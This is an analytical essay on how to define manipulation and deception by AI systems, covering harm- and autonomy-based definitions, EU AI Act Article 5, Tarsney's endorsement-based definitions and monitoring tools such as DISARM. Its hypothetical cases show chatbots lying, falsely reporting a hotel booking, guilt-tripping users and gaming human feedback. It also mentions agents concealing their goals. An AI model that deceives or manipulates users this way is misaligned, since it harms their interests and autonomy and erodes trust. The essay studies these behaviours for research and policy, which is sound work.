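Honest advice can leave people worse off, so harm to a person's interests can't identify manipulation by itself. A definition that requires such harm also needs a condition about the method, such as deception. Whether an act counts as manipulation then depends on luck. Suppose a trading app earns commission on every sale, and its chatbot invents a rumour to scare a woman into selling £10,000 of shares. The next day the shares fall to £7,000 for unrelated reasons. She is nearly £3,000 better off for having sold, so the chatbot did not harm her interests and, under this definition, did not manipulate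 her.

Barnhill's weaker condition handles this case better. It requires only that the influence make people fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are *typically* not in their self-interest. Selling in a panic over a false rumour typically loses money, so inducing the lucky sale still counts as manipulation.

But whether something is "typically" not in a person's self-interest can depend on the class of cases considered. False beliefs about health typically do people no good, but those that get inactive people walking may well help them. Barnhill's condition also covers influence that is not in someone's self-interest without being against it. A trick that gets people to give money to strangers would meet the condition even if they never missed the money, because such giving is rarely in the donor's self-interest.

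### When the choice turns out well

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm, which separates harm to autonomy from harm to interests. On their account, manipulation always does process harm, by damaging the target's autonomy or thinking, but it need not do outcome harm. Definitions based on autonomy and definitions based on interests therefore disagree most clearly about manipulation that helps people.

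Organ donation is a standard example. Far more people end up on the register with an opt-out form, which makes them donors unless they object, than with an opt-in form, which makes them donors only if they ask. Carroll and colleagues attribute the effect of such defaults to inertia and the mental effort of changing them. On the interests reading, an opt-out form does nothing wrong to someone who has no strong view about what happens to their body, but it may harm someone whose religion forbids donation and who never noticed the box.

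One could object that the opt-out form undermines autonomy by exploiting inertia, and El-Sayed and colleagues list defaults among the features that can contribute to harmful persuasion. But an opt-in form also exploits inertia, by keeping willing people off the register. If exploiting inertia is enough for manipulation, both forms manipulate people, in opposite directions. A form that requires everyone to tick yes or no before submitting it would avoid this, but it would annoy people who would rather not think about it.

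The two readings also differ on framing. A hospital's chatbot has to tell a patient about an operation that 90 in 100 people survive. "Ninety per cent survive" and "ten per cent die" describe the same risk, but patients are more willing to have the operation when they hear the survival rate. If the operation is the patient's best option, the interests reading allows the chatbot to mention only the survival rate to get her consent. The autonomy reading would have it give both figures, so that her decision doesn't depend on the wording.

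In the third case, a chatbot tells an inactive man that a daily walk will add ten years to his life, when the true figure is three. He starts walking, and his welfare rises from 60 to 70. If he had heard the true figure, he would have stayed inactive and his welfare would have remained at 60. The lie benefits him by 10 points, so he has no complaint on the interests reading, but he does on the autonomy reading because he based his decision on a false belief that the chatbot gave him to influence it.

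### Paternalism and over-inclusion

If only interests matter, the chatbot should go on exaggerating to anyone who will walk more as a result. It would be acting paternalistically, deciding what is good for people and shaping their beliefs to suit. One reply is that the example leaves out some of the harm lying does. Someone will probably catch a chatbot that exaggerates to millions of people, and its users may then ignore its accurate advice too. But if the man would lose 15 points from that loss of trust, and the chance of it is one in five, his expected loss is 3 points, which is less than his gain of 10. Lying still gives him a better expected result, and the result is best when the lie can't be detected.

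Another reply is to treat autonomy as part of a person's welfare. If being misled in itself lowers the man's welfare by 4 points, the lie still leaves him 6 points better off. It becomes harmful on balance only if his autonomy in this decision is worth more than 10 points, and nobody knows how to measure that. Someone who thinks the lie is wrong regardless of the number is relying on the autonomy reading.

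The autonomy reading, by contrast, includes too much. Every form has a layout and every statistic has a wording, and most of these layouts and wordings affect people's choices a little. A nurse who says "ninety per cent survive" because it sounds kinder uses the same words as the hospital's chatbot, so a definition based only on the words and their likely effect has to treat the two alike.

A definition based on harm to autonomy also has to allow for consent. A runner might set her app to tell her she has one kilometre left when she has two. The app then gives her a false belief to change what she does, but this doesn't seem to undermine her autonomy, since the deception was her idea. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that someone could meaningfully consent to a recommender influencing them to learn more mathematics.

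El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm for practical reasons. They argue that people agree about it more than about some outcomes, and that preventing it also prevents many bad outcomes, because someone whose biases a system has exploited is less likely to choose well. The claim about agreement seems right for threats and lies but not for defaults, since critics and defenders of nudging have long argued over whether it is manipulative. The claim about outcomes is plausible for a seller's chatbot but would need evidence for one built to get people to walk more.

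They also admit that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may give a client sound evidence for exercise and shame them about their body in the same session. A developer could label each of the coach's remarks separately, but the client makes one decision after hearing them all.

### Leaving harm out of the definition

These difficulties suggest defining manipulation by its method and using harm only to judge how serious a case is. A monitor built this way would flag both the exaggerated advice about walking and El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a chatbot that convinces a man he has no friends, which ends in self-harm. The developer would deal with the second case first because it is more harmful. People who disagree about whether the walking advice is wrong could still agree that it is manipulation, as Wood's neutral definition allows.

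Carroll and colleagues warn against a more extreme version of this idea, which classifies all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Almost any AI system that deals with people influences them, and many are useful because of it. This is a good objection to a definition that requires only intentional influence, but it is weaker against one that also requires trickery or interference with reasoning, because a maths tutor that explains fractions clearly does neither.

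People will still disagree about harm after it is moved out of the definition. Taking one point of welfare from each of a million users removes twenty times as much welfare in total as taking fifty points from each of a thousand, yet many people would help the thousand first. Carroll and colleagues expect that any attempt to say which changes in people's beliefs and preferences are harmful will be politically fraught. But with a severity score, the dispute affects only what a developer should do about a case, not how many cases are counted.

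### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits manipulation only when it involves both kinds of harm. A company that breaches it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so a court could interpret the article differently.

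The article applies when someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The system must use a technique that is subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The European Commission interprets these terms broadly. Subliminal techniques include influence whose workings or effects the person doesn't notice. Manipulative techniques include influence that people notice but cannot resist, which might cover some guilt trips.

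A technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended it to manipulate. The Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques from training data that contain them, citing Carroll and colleagues. A system may also learn them by gaming human feedback, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did. The technique doesn't count if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm.

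The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The objective can belong to the company that made the system, the company using it, or the system itself. Because an effect is enough, the prohibition does not require proof of intent.

Distortion is *material* if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This part of the article protects autonomy. It considers both what the person would otherwise have chosen and how well they were able to choose. The Commission would normally ask how the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it targets. When manipulation is highly personalised, an authority can consider the individual instead. Accurate information can also distort a decision. The Commission cites a consumer law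 ruling that true statements may mislead through their presentation, which could apply to the survival rate.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause *significant harm* to that person or to others, or be reasonably likely to. The Commission lists the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic. It would consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are generally not significant enough.

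| Condition | A well-being chatbot pushes users to exercise without rest or water | A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Exploits individual vulnerabilities | Subliminal |
| Objective or effect | Effect, even if the provider didn't intend it | Objective |
| Material distortion | Users do what they would not otherwise have done | Probably, if the technique works |
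| Significant harm | Heart attack or another serious health problem | Only temporary discomfort, outweighed by better health |
| Result | Prohibited | Not prohibited |

The Commission discusses the anti-smoking chatbot under the heading of manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. It therefore seems to treat harm as a condition for banning manipulation rather than as part of its definition. Consent, however, can affect whether a system counts as manipulative. The Commission describes an app that openly uses subliminal techniques to teach a language, with users' free agreement, as "not manipulative".

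### Autonomy below the threshold

The Commission says the prohibition exists to protect people's autonomy and well-being, yet loss of autonomy is not among the main harms it lists. A company can therefore impair someone's ability to decide for themselves without violating Article 5(1)(a), as long as it causes no other significant harm. For example, a chatbot might secretly play on a man's guilt until he leaves his church. A year later, his health, finances and mood are as good as before. He has lost control over one of the most important decisions of his life, but it is hard to identify a significant harm of the kinds the Commission lists.

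One reason for the threshold is that breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, and the Commission concludes that its prohibitions should have a narrow scope. Without the threshold, the article might also cover companies that send their staff fake phishing messages to teach them caution. Other laws cover some of what the threshold leaves out. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm, but it is concerned with people as consumers, so it wouldn't apply to the man who left his church, since he didn't buy anything.

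Franklin and colleagues raised a related objection to a 2023 draft, which, like the final text, was about distorting behaviour. They proposed covering preferences as well, because a system could change what people want long before it affects what they do. The Commission partly answers this by including the formation of opinions and beliefs in its account of impaired decision-making. But the article still requires a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and an authority would have to connect that decision to influence that may have happened years earlier.

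In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) expects the same difficulty with chatbots that people use for therapy. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates but thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm of this kind. The companion apps that plead with departing users present a similar problem. Losing half a minute is not significant harm, so a regulator would have to show how a year of these pleas had affected the user.

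How authorities will apply the threshold is still unclear. About a year after the prohibition took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and the other covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

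Neither new prohibition requires proof of significant harm in the individual case. According to the amendment's preamble, non-consensual intimate images threaten people's dignity and personal autonomy, among other things, and the ban depends on whether the person consented. Legislators could in principle protect people from manipulation in the same way, but consent to an image is much easier to define than consent to being influenced.

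## What a person would endorse with full information and time

People rarely get the chance to consent to being influenced, and those who do may not know what they are agreeing to. Tarsney's 2024 preprint, later published in *Philosophical Studies*, instead bases its definitions on what people would endorse if they had the relevant information and time to think about it. Researchers could in principle test these definitions on people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs.

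Tarsney wants stricter rules for AI systems than for humans. We accept it when a carmaker advertises its own safety award without mentioning a rival's more credible one, because we expect this and people are fairly evenly matched. An AI system that writes a personal message to every voter, or that drivers trust blindly to choose their route, could do far more damage without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty.

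Tarsney thinks a definition suited to such rules should meet three requirements. It should cover more than false statements, since a news channel can make a minority seem unusually violent just by accurately reporting every crime its members commit. It should not depend on the system's mental states, even in the "as if" form. And it should be *subjective*, meaning it compares people's beliefs and choices with what they would endorse, rather than with the truth or someone else's idea of what is good for them.

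An objective standard would permit well-meant trickery, and might require it. For example, a chatbot could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that the vaccine is generally safe. To tell benign cases from harmful ones, someone would have to decide which beliefs are rational and what is good for people. Tarsney does not want developers or regulators to build their own answers into AI systems.

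### Semi-ideal conditions

A person is in *semi-ideal conditions* for a question or choice if she has seen all the available information that bears on it and has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Tarsney then defines two terms:

- A statement is *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move the target's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
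- A statement is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move what she does further from what she would endorse doing in semi-ideal conditions.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because the person sees only the public record, has limited time, and may misread the evidence or reason badly. Tarsney chose them so that researchers could put real people in roughly this position and find out what they think. Researchers could not do this with fully ideal conditions, which would require a perfectly rational, all-knowing person.

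A person's informed self "endorses" something if she judges it appropriate for her actual self. Suppose a woman is choosing between two cars and has read no reviews. Her informed self, who has read them all, has no reason to read them again, but can still advise her to read them before buying.

The definitions do not require manipulation to be covert or to interfere with reasoning. A patient who takes a pharmacist's word for the right dose has not been manipulated, because he would endorse that dose after reading everything about the drug. Similarly, if a chatbot shames a man into having a suspicious mole checked, and he would endorse going once he knew the facts, the shaming was not manipulative by these definitions. Anyone who objects to the shaming itself needs a different definition.

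### How far is "further"?

Suppose a woman thinks a new railway line has a 30% chance of opening on time, but would put it at 60% in semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate is deceptive, and one that raises it to 50% is not. If a chatbot's summary overshoots and raises her estimate to 88%, she is slightly closer by absolute distance, because her estimate is now 28 percentage points from 60% instead of 30.

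Tarsney suggests using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *q* is the probability she would endorse and *p* is the one she has, the divergence for a yes-or-no question is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Before the summary, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. Afterwards it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.88) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.12), or about 0.25. By this measure the summary is deceptive, because it has moved her further away. The divergence penalises overconfidence more heavily, and she now gives a delay only a 12% chance, when with full information and time she would give it 40%.

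The divergence also depends on the order of *p* and *q*, which Tarsney doesn't specify. Here the verdict is the same in either order, but if the summary had raised her estimate to 87%, the order would change the verdict.

The choice between absolute distance and the divergence, as written above, matters only for statements that leave her between roughly 85% and 90%. An evaluator could choose a measure in advance, though the maker of an overconfident chatbot would have a reason to lobby for absolute distance.

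Choices often have no natural distance between them, so Tarsney offers an ordinal test, which only requires ranking them. The baseline is the option a person would choose if the system said nothing. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose an option that, from a semi-ideal vantage point, she would consider worse than the baseline in her actual circumstances.

Suppose a man would rank three pension funds A, B and C, from best to worst, if he had read everything about them. If he would have picked B on his own, a chatbot that talks him into C manipulates him. But if he would have picked C, a chatbot paid to sell B can keep quiet about A and still pass the test, because B is an improvement. The test therefore needs a baseline, which is what the person would have chosen without the chatbot, and the standard is low when that choice would have been bad.

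### Testing a system on people

Tarsney describes how evaluators could apply the definitions directly. They would compare what people believe or choose before and after seeing the system's output with what those people endorse in the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. They would repeat this for many people and questions, perhaps including prompts that ask the system to deceive. The results could serve as public trustworthiness scores, a training signal, or grounds for a regulatory ban.

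Tarsney considers this unrealistic at scale. Evaluating one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can cheaply fine-tune a model into many variants, each of which might mislead people differently.

The third measurement would probably take up most of the participants' time. If evaluators use 100 questions, with 50 people for each, and give each person five hours to read and think, it would take 25,000 hours. Ten-minute conversations with the chatbot would take the same number of people a little over 800 hours. But the informed answers don't depend on which chatbot is being tested, so evaluators could collect them once and reuse them until the evidence changed. They would then be comparing averages for different groups of people, which could hide the fact that a chatbot misleads a few vulnerable people.

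The experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* resembles a small version of this comparison. Its 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. They rated a relevant belief before and after the conversation. The researchers then revealed the hidden aim and asked them to evaluate the advice again. But participants did not re-rate the belief after learning the aim, or study the evidence on the topic, so the experiment measured how much their belief had changed but not what they would have believed in semi-ideal conditions.

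### Defensive systems and extreme transparency

Since people cannot check everything, Tarsney proposes that other AI systems help. A *defensive system* would flag misleading statements, add the missing context, and track models or organisations that regularly mislead. Developers could train it by rewarding comments that move readers towards the views people reach after sustained inquiry. A regulator might run the system, or a charity might offer one as a browser plug-in. If its use were compulsory, the public would need strong assurances that its training was politically neutral.

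Tarsney expects defensive systems to have a natural advantage, because leading people towards what they would believe on reflection is easier than leading them away from it. A system that misleads people usually has to say some false things and keep them consistent. But a dangerous system might need to succeed only once or twice.

*Extreme transparency* would help the defenders by requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the exact model that produced it, the prompt, and the full unedited output. The prompt would reveal whether someone had asked the model to mislead, and the full output would expose a campaign that quoted a trustworthy model selectively. Tarsney admits that such rules would be hard to enforce if powerful models were widely available rather than controlled by a few companies.

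Early experiments suggest that warnings can help people resist steering. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. People without protection followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, while those who got a warning from an animated dog whenever it detected such behaviour followed 53.7%. Making people write a response to each warning brought no detectable benefit. Each of the five groups had only about 30 people. *AI Watchdog* also cites earlier research in which faulty monitors drew people away from accurate content.

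DISARM, an interface that names the tactic and hidden aim behind a chatbot's replies, had a larger effect. People who used it moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* explains that the interface read the chatbot's own plan for each reply, so it did not have to detect anything. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately across 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

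This supports Tarsney's case for transparency, but a chatbot's prompt reveals less than its plan. For example, the chatbots that learned to manipulate from simulated users' approval could have had innocent prompts. All of DISARM's participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the warnings would also have discouraged them from taking good advice. A defensive system that did so would itself be misleading people by Tarsney's definition.

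### Problems with the public record

The definitions fail when a system has information that the public lacks. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot has garage files showing that a car has been in a crash. No public record mentions the crash, so a buyer who had read everything publicly available would put its probability at 20%. If the chatbot tells her the truth, her estimate rises to 95%. If it lies, her estimate falls to 5%. Because 5% is much closer to 20% than 95% is, the definitions, read literally, count the truth as more deceptive than the lie.

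The obvious fix is to count any information the system can access as available. An evaluator could then check which files the dealer had given the chatbot, without needing a theory of what the chatbot believes. The fix is harder to apply to an AI agent that conceals its own goals, because there may be no file that lists them. Such concealment is among Tarsney's main worries about future systems.

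AI systems also write a growing share of the public record. If a company fills the internet with machine-written praise for a useless supplement, someone who reads everything available may well come to trust the supplement. The definition would then count the company's advertisements as honest, because they lead people towards what they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Transparency rules would help here as well, because readers would presumably discount the reviews if they could see that one company had prompted ten thousand of them. The definition may therefore depend on such rules to work.

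Even when all the information is honest, the order in which people receive it can change what they conclude. Suppose residents read the same material to estimate how likely a proposed incinerator is to be safe. Those who read the engineers' reports first end up at 70%, and those who start with stories from people living near older incinerators end up at 50%. A statement that raises a resident's estimate from 55% to 65% moves her closer to the first group's answer but further from the second's.

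Evaluators could randomize the order and average the results. A more cautious rule would call a statement deceptive only if it led away from the answer under every reasonable order. A statement that lowered her estimate from 55% to 40% would still count as deceptive, but the one that raised it to 65% would not. Evaluators using this rule would label fewer statements deceptive, but a system could exploit any question where the order affects the answer.

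*On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, raises indeterminacy as a general problem for the view that people should value what an idealised version of themselves would value. Carlsmith doubts that this idealised version can provide a uniquely authoritative standard. A definition of manipulation can use a less authoritative standard because it only has to identify the clear cases, but it should then allow "undecided" as a result.

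### People who reason badly

Some people would reason badly even with full information. Suppose a man thinks it 60% likely that a vaccine causes autism. He distrusts doctors, and a month of reading would raise his estimate to 90%. By Tarsney's definition, a chatbot deceives him if it lowers his estimate to 30% with sound evidence, but not if it raises it to 80% with an invented case.

Tarsney accepts the risk of such results to avoid an outside judge of rationality, and trusts that people who hear both sides will respond reasonably, "or at least not disastrously". Because the definitions concern what a statement *tends* to do, a developer could also look at its effect on people in general, most of whom presumably reason better than this man. A separate rule against false statements would cover the invented case, and Tarsney considers truthfulness a suitable training objective, but not a sufficient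 one. None of this changes the verdict on the sound evidence if the chatbot shows it to this man alone.

Information can also change what a person cares about. According to a review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, the philosopher Connie Rosati objects that someone may not care about the same things as her fully informed self. For instance, the informed self may need empathy that the actual person lacks to grasp how her blunt criticism hurts her friends. This objection applies less to semi-ideal conditions because they supply only information and time, and she could read her friends' accounts without being moved. But if reading them did change her values, it would be unclear which self should judge in Tarsney's test, and her meta-preferences about that might also have changed.

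### Honest mistakes

A definition that does not require intent also covers mistakes. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026) gives the example of Mary, whose phone shows the wrong date. She sincerely tells John that it is Tuesday and shows him the phone, which convinces him. She has led him away from what he would believe if he knew the date, so her statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, though most people would say she made a mistake. A language model does the same if it has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists and uses one of those forums to convince a user.

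Thormann proposes a narrower category, strategic deception. The system must make a claim it represents as false, and must do so because of internal states that work like a desire for the listener to believe the claim and a belief that making it will achieve this. These states don't require a mind, and even a thermostat has very simple versions of them. Thormann grants that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not strategic deception. But a system that tracks what its listeners believe can tailor its falsehoods to them, so Thormann expects the narrower category to produce fewer false alarms about which systems are dangerous.

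Tarsney's broad category still suits the people affected, who need a correction whether the chatbot erred or lied. But in arguing that defensive systems are feasible, Tarsney also relies on the difference between hallucination, where a model confidently states something imaginary, and deception. Tarsney expects hallucination to decrease as models become more capable and deception to increase. The definition of deception does not make this distinction, since a convincing hallucination also leads people away from what they would endorse.

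Drawing it requires evidence about a model's internal states, and Thormann concedes that current evidence doesn't yet show that language models have the states that strategic deception requires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe the same trade-off in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They say that avoiding talk of mental states makes strategic deception difficult to consider at all, but that evaluating behaviour alone might be more fruitful.

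In many cases where an algorithm selects what people see, nobody can identify a manipulative intention or attitude. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, therefore thinks it a mistake to analyse such influence as manipulation, even where it is objectionable. Tarsney, by contrast, would keep the term "manipulation" and drop the requirement of intention. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it matters wherever a law or a company's policy prohibits "manipulation" by name.

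## Cases that test the definitions, and the line between manipulation and deception

Whether a company policy against manipulation also prohibits lying depends on how manipulation and deception are related. On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. The philosopher Thomas Carson adds that the deceiver must not think the belief is true, so a teacher who tells her class something false that she believes has not deceived them.

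Applying this definition to an AI system requires a definition of belief that works for something that may have no mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a behavioural test from Ward and others. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it had observed that the statement is false. Deception requires, among other things, that the target believe something false and that the deceiver not act as though it were true. Suppose a chatbot gets an error message when it tries to book a hotel room, but tells the customer that the room is booked and keeps trying to book it. She stops looking for other hotels, which she would not have done if she had seen the error message, so she believes she has a room. The chatbot is still trying to book the room, so it is not acting as though she has one.

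Some philosophers think that all deception is manipulation, some think that all manipulation is deception, and Shlomo Cohen thinks that both are wrong.

### Deception as one kind of manipulation

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that very different cases of manipulation are all attempts to move one of the victim's levers (a belief, desire or emotion) away from its ideal setting. In one example, a swindler poses as a police officer investigating a bank teller and gets a woman to withdraw her life savings. In another, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. In a third, B. F. Skinner's students reportedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. A lie moves a belief away from its ideal setting, so lying is manipulation. But manipulation is the wider category, because Satan says nothing false and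 the students say nothing at all. Carroll and colleagues also treat deception as a special case of manipulation, on the grounds that manipulation need not create false beliefs.

Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that when the victim is uncertain, deceiving her need not add a false premise to her reasoning, but must involve manipulating her response. Poker may illustrate this. A player with a weak hand bets heavily, and his opponent folds. All her premises were true, including that he sometimes bluffs, but he was counting on how she would respond to the bet. On their view, this kind of deception is covert manipulation.

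### Manipulation as inherently deceptive

Robert Goodin took the opposite view in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interference is manipulative on Goodin's test only if it is deceptive and goes against the presumed will of the person subject to it. The second condition excludes the runner's app that understates the remaining distance because she told it to.

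Radim Belohrad has given the most developed argument that all manipulation is deceptive. As *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) reconstructs it, manipulators always hide their true intentions, and hiding them gives the target a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind, which is deception. Klenk points out that anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence is committed to much the same conclusion. If the influence is hidden, the target has either a wrong idea of the manipulator's intentions or none, and Klenk thinks both plausibly count as deception in a broad sense.

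A companion app can put the first step in doubt. Suppose a user says goodnight, and the app replies that it will now have to spend the whole evening alone. She knows that it is software, that it doesn't get lonely, and that its maker wants her to stay. She feels guilty anyway and stays for ten more minutes. She has no false belief about the app or its purpose, yet many people would say that it manipulated her. Someone could insist that her guilt includes the false belief that leaving would be wrong. But people often feel guilty about things they know are harmless, and she may be doing the same.

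Cohen describes similar cases between people. Two parents are discussing whether to go camping, and the one who wants to go calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. The other parent sees exactly what has happened and gives in, because disappointing the children would be worse than camping.

Belohrad has two replies. The first is that although victims sometimes see through a manipulator, the manipulator could not openly state the intention and still succeed. Cohen answers with open-label placebos, which evidence suggests work even though doctors tell patients that they are placebos. Belohrad's second reply is that openly pushing someone into something is coercion. Cohen thinks this would excuse far too much. A husband who gave in to open seduction could say that his lover had coerced him into adultery, and doctors could say that charming sales representatives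 had coerced them into prescribing their drugs. The reply also implies, oddly, that if the companion app's open plea is coercion, a hidden one should be worse coercion, because people usually have more control over how they respond to an influence they know about.

Cohen rejects the second step too. In one example, Isaac is recovering from a stroke and feels worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and was about to buy one, but she remembers that he was proud of his carpentry and is fond of her, so she asks him to make it. He thinks she has come for help, but her real purpose is to help him. Cohen says that Nicole manipulates Isaac but does not deceive him, because she does need a shelf and has no duty to tell him why she asked him. A general duty to reveal one's intentions would destroy people's privacy.

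That defence works less well for AI systems. A shopping chatbot has no private life to protect. Cohen also accepts Carson's point that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide it, and users may well expect an assistant to tell them when a seller has paid for its advice. The companion app is therefore a better counterexample to Goodin's view than Nicole, at least for software.

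### Overlap, with a difference in method

Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, distinguishes the two by how they make someone's judgement go wrong. Both can produce a false belief, but deception supplies false content to a judgement that is otherwise working normally, while manipulation interferes with how the judgement works.

In one of Cohen's examples, a shop puts up a sign saying that customers who pay by credit card must pay 3% more. The owner of a nearby shop presents the same information as a discount for cash, expecting most people to conclude, wrongly, that his shop is cheaper. In another example, a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm and will think the pills are stronger than a rival's identical orange ones. The second shopkeeper and the drug company intentionally cause false beliefs, so both are deceivers on the traditional definition.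 Cohen calls them manipulators who deceive nobody, since the shopkeeper's sign is accurate and a colour is neither true nor false. A company that gives its chatbot a calm, confident voice so that users will overestimate its accuracy would also be a deceiver on the traditional definition, but a manipulator who deceives nobody on Cohen's view.

In 2018 Cohen leaned towards treating deception as a kind of manipulation, but in the 2023 paper he argues that some deception is not manipulation. In one example, Smith is in a foul mood when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. He knows the answer, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. According to Cohen, manipulators pay attention to their targets, work out what moves them and give them a part in some scheme. Smith does none of this. He just wants the passer-by to go away, and his lie works because people understand English.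 Cohen compares such a lie to turning someone's head so that they can't see something, which is closer to coercion than to manipulation.

A second example is Larry, who tells beautiful false stories for the pleasure of inventing them and doesn't care what effect they have. Cohen says Larry deceives people without manipulating them, because manipulation requires trying to influence someone and Larry isn't trying to. Unlike Smith's case, this example depends on a weaker definition of deception than the traditional one, because Larry intends to say false things but doesn't intend to cause false beliefs.

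El-Sayed and colleagues would disagree with Cohen about Smith, because they hold that deception always circumvents a person's capacity for rational decision-making. Cohen thinks that a simple lie leaves that capacity working but gives it false information. His description seems more accurate, since the passer-by draws a sensible conclusion from what he has heard. That alone doesn't show that the lie isn't manipulative, and Cohen concedes that without a full theory of manipulation his example is suggestive rather than decisive. Noggle counts it as manipulation to give someone a belief that one thinks is false. The swindler's victim also reasons sensibly from a lie, and most people would readily say that he manipulated her.

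On Cohen's view, a true statement can be used either to deceive or to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of stopping someone from boarding a plane by listing real, recent crashes. If the list implies that flying has become unusually dangerous and the traveller believes it, the speaker has deceived him, because Cohen counts a false implication as a false statement. If the list doesn't imply this but is so vivid that he overestimates the risk, his judgement has gone wrong and Cohen would call it manipulation. If he still believes the correct statistics but is too frightened to fly, he has no false belief, and the speaker has manipulated him without deceiving him on each of the three views except Goodin's.

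Cohen also thinks the distinction matters morally, because deception breaks a duty not to say what is false, while avoiding manipulation would require making sure that other people reason well, which is a weaker duty or no duty at all. *Deceiving versus manipulating* objects that misleading people without communicating falsehoods is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online, and argues that Cohen's view would make much of what happens on the internet morally better than traditional deception. The paper distinguishes deception from manipulation by evidence instead of communication, and denies that deception is morally worse.

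The companion app's open plea is strong evidence that a definition of manipulation should not require deception. It is harder to settle whether every lie is manipulation, but a policy doesn't have to, because it can name both manipulation and deception, as the EU's AI Act does by listing "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques separately.

### Deception in definitions for AI

Researchers who define both manipulation and deception for AI take a position on how the two are related. Kenton and colleagues define deception without intent, following biologists who study animal signals. A system deceives a person if the person registers a signal from it, the person's response benefits the system, that response would be appropriate if the signal meant X, and X is false. White lies count even when they help the person. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which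 the person forms a false belief and acts on it in a way that benefits the system.

A false belief is also one of the faulty mental states in Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation, so nearly every case they define as deception is manipulation too. Silence may be an exception, because only their definition of deception explicitly includes withholding a signal. A used-car chatbot that doesn't mention a car's crash might therefore deceive the buyer without manipulating her, though this difference is probably an accident of wording.

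Under Tarsney's definitions, deception concerns beliefs and manipulation concerns choices, so the two overlap but each can occur without the other. If a chatbot tells a tourist the wrong year for a museum's opening and he visits just as he would have anyway, the chatbot has deceived him but not manipulated him. The companion's plea manipulates the user without deceiving them if they would rather be asleep.

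### Ten cases and five definitions

The same set of cases can show where whole definitions differ. The table applies five of them:

- *As-if intent*: the system acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone, as in the preprint by Carroll and colleagues.
- *Hidden influence*: the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. This is Susser and colleagues' view without their requirement that someone intend the influence.
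- *Benefit and cause*: Kenton and colleagues' definition, in which the response benefits the system and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure.
- *Inaction baseline*: the person's states of mind develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use this to define influence, not manipulation, but other researchers have equated manipulation with any significant change in preferences.
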